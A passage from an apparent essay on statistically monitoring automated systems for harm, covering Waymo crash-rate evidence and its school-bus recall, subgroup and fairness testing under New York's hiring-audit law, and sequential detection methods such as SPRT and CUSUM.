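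The other Atlanta comparisons were significant because those crashes are more common. At the benchmark rates on the data page, human drivers would have had about 15 airbag crashes in the first 5.4 million miles. Waymo's reported reduction of 94% implies that its cars had one. The chance of one or fewer crashes when 15 are expected is about 1 in 200,000. For injury crashes, the corresponding numbers are roughly 35 for human drivers and 5 for Waymo.

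A drop in airbag crashes makes a drop in serious crashes likely, but a fault could still cause rare and severe ones. Results from other cities are stronger evidence, because serious crashes fell there by at least as much as airbag crashes. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, shows how an insurer might combine the two kinds of evidence. The method averages a city's own crash rate with the rate elsewhere, and gives the city's own rate more weight as its data grow. Using 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities, Jang finds that each city's own record should get a weight of only 12% to 46%. The weight would be lower still for serious crashes alone, so most of the reason to expect few of them in Atlanta comes from other cities' data.

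### The dispute over the comparison

Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies it did with partners. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Waymo must also report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which can act against companies that report incorrectly.

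Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and, over 50 million driverless miles, counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, the driverless cars did 3% worse than human drivers, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

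Even this study had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report them. Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to that of human drivers, which seems very unlikely. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

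Human drivers often don't report their crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones. An uncorrected comparison is therefore biased against Waymo, but a correction can go too far. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious crashes this way. Teoh and colleagues leave out minor Waymo crashes instead of estimating the missing human ones, but this depends on their judgement of what people would report. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed across all companies.

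The objection about roads is stronger. Waymo's cars drive on mapped city streets, and its comparison leaves out freeways. To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive. The cities also get little snow. The results are therefore good evidence about safety on these streets, but weak evidence about places with snowy winters, such as Minneapolis.

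Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars to injure. About half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was in the car. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, which suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

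### Software updates

All these totals combine many versions of the software. Jang calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk", unlike the gradual changes in a population of human drivers. A hundred million safe miles with old software are evidence about a new release only if the two versions behave alike.

Waymo answers that most of its data come from recent miles, that combining versions is normal in vehicle safety research, and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each release. The first point is largely true, since 37% of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026. Subtracting the previous update from the latest one also gives figures for April to June 2026, when Waymo had about 28 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 160. If Waymo did not revise its earlier figures,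 the reduction was still over 80% that quarter. Teoh and colleagues' independent data, by contrast, end in 2024.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also a poor way to find a bad release. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the rate would still be 64% below the human benchmark. To catch the doubling, Waymo has to compare the release with its own earlier record. As with the hospital, a test for a doubling needs enough data to expect about nine injury crashes at the earlier rate.

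| Crash outcome | Miles to detect a doubling of Waymo's own rate | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 13 million | 3 weeks |
| Airbag set off | 31 million | 8 weeks |
| Serious or fatal injury | 810 million | 4 years |

The figure in the last row is rough because the baseline rests on three crashes. But a release may be in wide use for only a couple of months, so Waymo would replace it long before it had enough serious crashes to show that it was worse. This test takes longer as the cars become safer.

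### A fault that crash rates missed

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. A software release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, they sometimes concluded that they were blocking the bus and should move. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives most of the dates:

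- **20 August 2025:** Waymo releases the software, which reaches the fleet broadly in mid-September.
- **22 September:** In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds before the bus has retracted its stop arm.
- **17 October:** NHTSA opens an investigation.
- **30 October:** A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars.
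- **10 December:** Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The fault caused no collisions, so it could not have appeared in any crash rate. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a school bus in September, and that NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a media report. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passings. Waymo's own monitoring found the 22 September case, and its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in illegal passings, an early signal that can be counted before any child is injured.

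A single event can be enough to prompt a safety change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Waymo changed its operations the same day and later recalled the earlier software.

It is harder to tell from individual incidents whether a repair has worked. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials pointed to at least three passings after the November fix. Another, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same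 bus.

On 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, which was that most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the period after it was almost a year and the period before it about two months. To compare the two rates, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

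## Small groups and unequal treatment

A fault that affects only a few people barely changes the overall rate, so it can go unnoticed for years. In the hospital example, the group makes up 5% of patients, so a rise in its error rate raises the overall rate by only one-twentieth as much.

### A fault that affects 5% of patients

Suppose a fault doubles the rate of serious harm, from 2% to 4%, but only in the group that makes up 5% of the hospital's cases. The rate for everyone else stays at 2%, so the overall rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 2.1%. The relative rate is 2 within the group and 1.05 across the hospital.

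With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a test on all patients needs about 123,000 decisions to detect a rise in the harm rate from 2% to 2.1%. Collecting that many takes two and a half years, during which the fault causes 123 excess harms, all of them in the group. After one year, the test has only 48% power.

If the hospital tests the group separately, it needs about 390 cases from that group. Collecting them takes 57 days and 7,800 decisions, and the fault causes 8 excess harms in that time.

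The overall test does so badly because a fault confined to a group with share s of the patients raises the overall harm rate by only s times the excess in the group. The number of decisions needed grows with the inverse square of the excess, so the overall test needs about 1/s² times as many decisions as it would if the fault affected all patients. A separate test of the group needs only about 1/s times as many, because a share s of the decisions concern the group. The overall test should therefore take about 1/s times as long as the separate test, or 20 times here. The actual figure is 16 because the group's higher harm rate also makes its count vary more, which slows the separate test.

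Smaller groups fare much worse under the overall test. If the group made up 1% of cases, that test would need 3 million decisions, or 61 years, and the fault would harm 608 people in that time. The separate test would take nine months, and the fault would harm 8 people, as before.

An overall test can also miss the fault no matter how much data it uses. Suppose a new version of the model doubles the rate of harm in the 5% group but lowers everyone else's rate from 2% to 1.89%. The overall rate is still 2%, so there is no change for the test to detect.

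### The price of testing 20 groups

The hospital doesn't know in advance which group a fault will affect, so it may want to test several. If it divides its patients into 20 groups and tests each at a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect one false alarm even when the model is working. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each group's test gets a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5%. The stricter threshold raises zα from 1.645 to 2.807, so each test needs about 780 cases instead of 390.

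| Test | Cases from the affected group | All decisions | Time to make them | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 6,160 | 123,000 | 2.5 years | 123 |
| The group alone | 390 | 7,800 | 57 days | 8 |
| The group as one of 20, with correction | 780 | 15,600 | 114 days | 16 |

The correction doubles the number of people harmed before the test, but that number is still about an eighth of what it would be with the overall test. These figures are slightly optimistic because they rely on the normal curve. The IARC shortcut gives about 970 cases and 19 excess harms for the corrected test.

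Testing 100 groups instead of 20 raises the number of cases each test needs by only a quarter, to about 980. The larger problem is that the groups are smaller. If each of the 100 groups makes up 1% of patients, the hospital needs 98,000 decisions, or about two years, to collect enough cases from any one of them.

If the hospital has particular reason to worry about one group, it can give that group half of the 5% and divide the rest among the other 19. That group then needs about 480 cases, and each of the others needs about 860.

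Analysts have to choose the groups before they look at the results. An analyst who searches hundreds of combinations of age, sex, language and diagnosis, and then tests the one with the worst results, has in effect tested them all. The same applies to anyone who compares groups in a stream of incident reports.

### Unequal decisions and the four-fifths rule

Sometimes the aim is to monitor the decisions themselves, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants knows immediately how many men and women the software rejected. It doesn't need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, which it can't observe. But it still needs enough applicants to tell a real disparity from chance.

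The usual test in the United States is the *four-fifths rule*. It divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get the *impact ratio*. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the threshold.

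The amount of data needed to detect a given ratio between two groups' selection rates depends on how high the rates are. A two-sided 5% test (one that looks for a difference in either direction) with 80% power needs about 390 people in each group to distinguish rates of 50% and 40%, but about 6,750 in each group to distinguish 5% and 4%. The gap between the second pair of rates is one-tenth as large, which alone would require 100 times the data. Chance variation is smaller at low rates, however, so the increase is only about 17 times.

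The number of people who lose out before the test differs much less. 39 fewer women advance than would have at the men's rate in the first case, and 67 fewer in the second. As with the triage model, this number depends mainly on the ratio.

An employer that only checks whether the ratio of selection rates between groups is below 0.8 will get many false alarms in small samples. If a tool has a 30% chance of selecting each applicant, regardless of group, and there are two groups of 100, one group's observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 30% of the time. With seven groups of 100, the lowest rate will be less than four-fifths of the highest about 95% of the time. With 1,000 in each of the seven groups, that chance falls to about 2%.

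### What New York City's audits showed

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Employers must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, and according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says employers need not act on the results.

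A few months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly companies that hired graduates of their university, and found 18 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or the law doesn't apply to it.

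The 13 reports left after removing duplicates contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but selective publication is at least as plausible an explanation. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 has good reason not to publish, since the audit could help someone sue.

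The larger study, *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race rather than sex alone. An audit contains many ratios and needs only one low one to count, which explains some of the apparent conflict with the earlier study. But neither figure is much evidence about discrimination without the number of applicants behind each ratio. When an audit compares seven racial groups, chance can easily produce a low ratio or hide a real disparity.

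Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known members of a group, and another 50 applicants are of unknown race. If all 50 belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150). If the top group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones in race and sex, the figure drops to 28%.

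The city's rules allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid distorted results from small samples, which is reasonable, but the cutoff should be based on the number of people in the group, because that determines power. In an audit of 500,000 applicants, a group with a share of 1.9% has 9,500 members, enough to detect a ratio of 0.8 even at selection rates of 5% and 4%. The auditor could leave that group out, but would have to report a nearly meaningless ratio for a group of 30 in an audit of 1,000 applicants, because its share is 3%. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups, which left applicants in the omitted groups with no protection from the audit.

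Employers with little data can pool it with data from other employers that use the same tool. This increases power, but it also causes the same dilution that hid the fault in the hospital. Suppose 20 equally large employers pool their data. Nineteen of them select 50% of both men and women, while one selects 50% of men and 25% of women. The pooled rate for women is 48.75%, so the pooled impact ratio is 0.975. The employer whose own ratio is 0.5 can publish the pooled ratio as its own audit.

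Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. One employer might select half of its applicants and another a tenth, each without regard to sex. If 80% of the men apply to the first and 80% of the women to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit's data comes from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in different employers' reports, which they call silent duplicates. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to contribute its own data to the pooled data, but a small contribution would hardly change the result.

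The rules let employers use test data when they have too little data for a "statistically significant" audit. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real people. Statistical significance is a property of a result, so a workable rule would have to state how large a disparity the audit should be able to detect, and with what power.

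The audits are also a poor way to detect that a tool has become worse. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones. Most audits gave no version number, so a reader couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had.

### Whether to keep a simple threshold

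Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* makes the best-known objections to the four-fifths rule. The first is that it has never been a legal rule. The 1978 guidelines call it a rule of thumb, and courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

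Their second objection is that the rule ignores sample size. They compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. Even at the larger firm, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.41 to 1.09, so equal treatment remains possible.

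The rule's result also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If a firm hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the firm fails. If a second firm hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and the first firm's is half a point. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first firm is the greater threat to equal opportunity. Comparing rejection rates strengthens their point, because the second firm rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

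Many tools produce a score, and the impact ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. New York's audits use the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few per cent. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.90. If the employer raises the cutoff so that 5% of the first group pass, 3.8% of the second group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.77.

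Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers who use the rule as a target. Given enough data, a tool that picks applicants at random will pass any test of equal selection rates, but it will be useless. A developer can also add well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to the test data, which raises the ratio without changing the tool. If the test is for statistical significance, a developer who uses a small dataset is less likely to find a significant disparity. In New York, auditors may have similar freedom to choose the data. One auditor told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

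These are good reasons not to treat 0.8 as proof of anything, but they don't show that regulators should do without a threshold. A significance test alone has the opposite weakness. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ significantly, but hardly anyone would want an investigation over that. A minimum size of disparity is still needed, as it was for the hospital. The agencies that wrote the guidelines wanted a practical way to direct their attention to serious discrepancies, and a rough number may be enough for that.

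Raghavan and Kim themselves stress another advantage of comparing selection rates, which is that it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of who was a good applicant. If managers have long underrated one group, a tool trained on their ratings may look accurate for everyone, but the gap in selection rates remains visible. The comparison can also push a firm to look for a less unequal tool, since models that are about equally accurate may differ greatly in whom they select. Raghavan and Kim would keep such tests as a first step in litigation and as one part of an audit before release, provided passing the audit gives a firm no immunity.

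Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a floor for impact ratios, even if the floor is "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". They argue that when a law requires only publication, an employer with a bad result may find it safer to hide the result than to fix the tool. A floor would give the employer a reason to fix the tool, at least if the law also required every audit to go to the regulator. Enforcement would have to improve too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective.

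A floor would work better if it applied to the confidence interval instead of the ratio alone. An interval entirely below 0.8 would call for an explanation, one entirely above it would count as a pass, and one that included 0.8 would be inconclusive. This puts the burden on the employer to collect enough data, as the reversed test did for the hospital. If a tool selects two groups at the same rate, showing with 80% power that the ratio is above 0.8 takes about 250 people in each group when that rate is 50%, and about 4,700 when it is 5%. Many employers will never have that many applicants from a small group, and those employers should state this in their audits.

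## Watching continuously without raising false alarms

Repeating the 5% test every month on all the outcomes collected so far can catch a fault whenever it starts, but each repeat adds another chance of mistaking bad luck for a fault.

In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and researchers look at the data five times, using a two-sided 5% test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2%. Five tests on separate data would give 23%, but each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The chance rises to 32% with 50 looks and approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely. For the hospital's one-sided test, it is about 13% with five looks.

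People who run experiments on websites make the same mistake. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives an example in which testing after every observation produces a false positive rate of 26.1%. He also notes that at least one software package would stop an experiment automatically at the first significant result.

The simplest remedy is to set the number and timing of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe the table that made this practical for doctors. Testing ten times at the 5% level raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and lowering the level to 1.07% for each test keeps the rate at 5%. A fixed schedule suits a drug trial, which ends after its last patient, better than a triage model that may run for years.

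### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) for quality control during the Second World War. The test has no fixed sample size, and the hospital can check the result after every case. Before starting, the hospital must specify the baseline rate, the rate that would indicate a fault, the false-alarm rate α and the probability β of missing the fault.

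The test keeps a running score of how much better the fault explains the outcomes than the baseline does. Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability under the fault divided by its probability under the baseline:

- A harmed patient adds ln(0.025/0.02), or 0.223.
- An unharmed patient adds ln(0.975/0.98), or −0.0051.

One harm therefore adds about as much to the score as 44 unharmed patients subtract from it. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and concludes that the model is working when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 5% and β at 20%, these limits are 2.77 and −1.56.

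A score of 2.77 means that the outcomes so far are 16 times as probable under the fault as under the baseline. Every sequence of outcomes that ends in an alarm is at least 16 times as probable under the fault, so the chance of a false alarm is at most a sixteenth of the chance of a true one, however often the hospital looks. With an 80% chance of a true alarm, the chance of a false one is at most 5%.

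By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 2,400 decisions on average if the model is working, and about 3,200 if it has the fault from the start, by which time the fault has caused about 16 excess harms. The single test needed 5,230 decisions in either case. The sequential test usually needs fewer because it can stop early when the evidence is clear, but an unlucky run can take longer than the single test.

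*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the method to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007. It tested each hospital year by year for a doubling of the odds of death, with α at 5% and β at 10%, and adjusted for how ill the patients were. The test flagged six of the 83 yearly hospital records, while the state's public reports had identified five. This is reasonable agreement, but there are too few flagged records to estimate reliably how often the test would miss a bad hospital.

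For continuous monitoring, the SPRT has a serious flaw. It stops once it reaches a verdict, but a model that works today may fail later. The hospital could remove the lower limit and let the score run on, but then the score would keep falling while the model worked well. After a year without a fault, it would be around −27.5. A fault that began then would have to raise the score from there to the alarm limit, which would take more than 50,000 decisions and cause over 250 excess harms.

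### The cumulative sum chart

In 1954 E. S. Page solved this problem with the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM. It uses the same scores as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score of the latest patient)

The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold, h. Good results can lower S to zero but not below it, so a long run of them can't offset later harm. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units in England and Wales, reset its chart to zero for this reason.

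The user must specify the baseline, the faulty rate to catch, and h, which controls the average number of decisions between false alarms. Unlike the SPRT, the CUSUM doesn't limit the overall probability of a false alarm, because any chart that runs long enough will eventually raise one.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund connects the threshold to the delay. It uses the average movement of the score per decision, ignoring the reset at zero. When the model works, the score falls by I₀ = 0.00055 on average. Under the fault, it rises by I₁ = 0.00059. Then

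average decisions between false alarms ≈ (e^b − b − 1)/I₀

average delay ≈ (b + e^−b − 1)/I₁

where b is h plus a small correction, here about 0.07, because the score usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

Suppose the hospital will accept one false alarm per 50,000 decisions, or one a year. Setting the first expression equal to 50,000 gives b = 3.46, so h is about 3.4. The second expression then gives a delay of about 4,220 decisions, with 21 excess harms. The next table shows how the delay grows as the hospital accepts fewer false alarms.

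| Average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Average delay in decisions | Days to make them | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 | 4,220 | 31 | 21 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 5,260 | 38 | 26 |
| 10 years | 5.6 | 7,850 | 57 | 39 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer less than doubles the detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. These delays start at the first faulty decision and exclude the 90-day wait for outcomes. They also assume the worst case, in which the chart is at zero when the fault starts. The chart is usually a little higher, so the average delay is closer to 3,700 decisions, with 18 excess harms.

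The 26 excess harms under the single test can't be compared fairly with the CUSUM's 21, because the two methods have different false-alarm rates. If the hospital ran the single test on one batch of 5,230 decisions after another, it would have a false alarm about every 105,000 decisions. Catching the fault would take about 6,500 decisions on average, even if the fault began at the start of a batch. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would take about 5,300. That improvement is worthwhile, but most of the excess harms would still occur.

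Hospitals also use an older and simpler tool, the Shewhart chart, which plots each month's figure against fixed limits. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2018) presents it as a way to distinguish ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. With the usual limit of three standard deviations, the triage hospital would raise an alarm in any month with more than 110 harms. If a fault multiplied the harm rate by 1.25, the count would exceed that limit in about one month in four, so detection would take nearly four months. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate would take about two and a half months, because it combines the excess harms from several bad months, even if none would raise an alarm alone. The Shewhart chart is good enough for a fault that doubles the harm rate, which it would detect in the first full month.

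Detection is not much slower when the hospital misjudges the size of the fault. If it tunes its chart to a 1.25-fold rise in the harm rate and the rate actually doubles, the average delay is about 820 decisions, compared with 600 for a chart tuned to a doubling. The longer delay results in 16 excess harms instead of 12.

Patients also differ in their underlying risk. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, gives scores that allow for this. If p is a patient's expected probability of death and R is the odds ratio the chart should detect, a death scores ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a survival scores ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)). For the triage fault, R is 1.256. Harm to a patient with a 20% risk then adds 0.18 to the chart, while harm to one with a 0.2% risk adds 0.23. When no harm occurs, the high-risk patient lowers the chart about 100 times as much as the low-risk one. *Monitoring surgical performance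 using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) applied this method to heart operations in which 461 patients, or 6.6%, died within 30 days. The adjustment depends on accurate estimates of p. If those come from the triage model itself, a fault in the model could raise both the harm and the expected risk, and the chart could then miss the fault.

### Unknown faults: MaxSPRT

Vaccine regulators rarely know in advance how large a side effect might be. In 2011 Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a version of Wald's test for drug and vaccine surveillance, the *maximised* SPRT or MaxSPRT, which doesn't require the user to name a faulty rate. At each look, it uses whichever raised rate best fits the data so far. If c people have come to harm and the baseline predicts μ, the score is

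c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise.

Choosing the rate after seeing the data makes a high score easier to reach by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than for a test of one fixed rate. To calculate the threshold, the user must specify the baseline, the false-alarm rate and the maximum length of surveillance, measured in expected harms. The test then limits the probability of any false alarm over that whole period.

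This works well for a new vaccine, whose side effects are present from the first dose, but badly for a triage model that starts failing after working well for a year, because the comparison always includes results from the start. With a threshold of about 4, the hospital would need more than 20,000 decisions to detect the 1.25 fault after it began, and over 100 people would be harmed unnecessarily in that time. Restarting the test at intervals would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

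### Tests by betting

A newer family of methods treats a test as a gambling game. Imagine that the hospital starts with £1 and bets, patient by patient, that harm is more common than the baseline. After each outcome, it multiplies its money by

1 + λ(x − p₀)

where x is 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 if not, p₀ is the baseline rate, and λ is the size of the stake. The hospital may change λ as it learns, but must fix it before seeing the next outcome.

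If the true rate is the baseline, the game is fair and the money averages £1 however long the hospital plays. At most one gambler in 20 can then ever turn £1 into £20, because otherwise the average would exceed £1. This result is called *Ville's inequality*. If the hospital raises an alarm when its money reaches £20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. Statisticians call the running total an *e-process*.

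This method gives the hospital more freedom over when to check the results and when to stop than any other described here. The hospital can check after every patient, stop because a journalist has called, or continue past its planned stopping point, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. It must specify only the baseline, the false-alarm rate and a rule for setting stakes.

With λ at 0.255, each harm multiplies the money by 1.25 and each unharmed patient multiplies it by 0.995. The logarithms of these factors are the scores used in Wald's test, the SPRT. If the fault is present from the start, the hospital reaches £20 after an average of roughly 5,100 decisions and about 25 excess harms. If the hospital doesn't know the size of the fault, it must learn a good stake along the way, which takes longer.

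The £1 bet tends to lose money while there is no fault. After a year of normal results, it has typically shrunk to about a trillionth of a pound, and it must recover that loss before the hospital can detect a fault that starts then. To avoid this, the hospital can start a new £1 bet with every decision and raise an alarm when all the bets together are worth £50,000. False alarms then come at least 50,000 decisions apart on average, but the hospital gives up the 5% lifetime guarantee, as it did with the CUSUM.

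### How short the delay can be

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that there is a limit to how quickly any such method can work. Suppose false alarms come at least γ decisions apart on average. Then the average delay, for a fault that starts at the worst moment for the method, cannot be much shorter than

ln(γ)/I₁

as γ becomes very large. I₁ is the same quantity as before, the average evidence that one outcome provides when the fault is present. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a sharper result. For any false-alarm rate, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM tuned to the right fault.

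The limit applies to every method that uses only the outcomes, including one that a machine-learning team might build, because they all receive the same sequence of harmed and unharmed patients. A working model sometimes produces, by chance, a sequence that looks just like the start of a fault. A method that raises an alarm sooner when there is a fault must also raise one sooner on these chance sequences. To detect faults sooner than the limit allows, the hospital must accept more false alarms or find data that provide more information per patient, such as better estimates of each patient's risk or signs of trouble that appear before any outcome.

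The formula is often misleading at realistic false-alarm rates. For the hospital, ln(50,000) is 10.8, which gives a delay of 18,300 decisions and 91 excess harms, but the CUSUM's delay is 4,220 decisions. The CUSUM isn't beating a true lower bound, because the formula is accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare.

The error is large because the formula treats each of the 50,000 decisions as a separate opportunity for a false alarm, when a single decision provides almost no evidence about so small a fault. The score of a working model takes about 1,800 decisions to drift down by one unit, so 50,000 decisions contain only about 27 stretches of that length. The logarithm of 27 is 3.3, which is close to the b of 3.46 in Siegmund's approximation. For a larger fault that doubles the harm rate, the formula gives 1,360 decisions and the best CUSUM takes 600, which is still a poor estimate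 but is off by a factor of about two instead of four.

At one false alarm a year, the minimum worst-case detection delay is about 21 people. Lorden's formula alone gives a longer delay, so a planner who relied on it might wrongly abandon outcome monitoring as too slow.

### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals show how much earlier such charts might have raised an alarm. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, babies died after heart surgery at an unusually high rate in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered over 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998.

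Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, ran the tests on past records as if the results were just coming in. The records covered Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, Bristol's heart patients under the age of one, and the adult patients of a team of London heart surgeons. The London surgeons showed no significant departure from expected performance.

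At Bristol, a chart with reasonable limits could have signalled once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was available, because the register allowed comparison with other hospitals. The public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit, so an alarm could have saved some of them. But nobody could have drawn the chart without a trustworthy baseline, and Spiegelhalter (1999) needed a full review of several data sources for the inquiry to establish how Bristol compared with other centres.

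A monitoring chart would have flagged Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on which doctors he was compared with. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) gives the earlier date, the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He killed his 65th known victim in January 1986, so even the earlier signal would have come only after about 64 murders. Most of his killings came later. But Spiegelhalter and Best stress that this detection was only theoretical, since nobody had data at the time on death rates among individual family doctors' patients.

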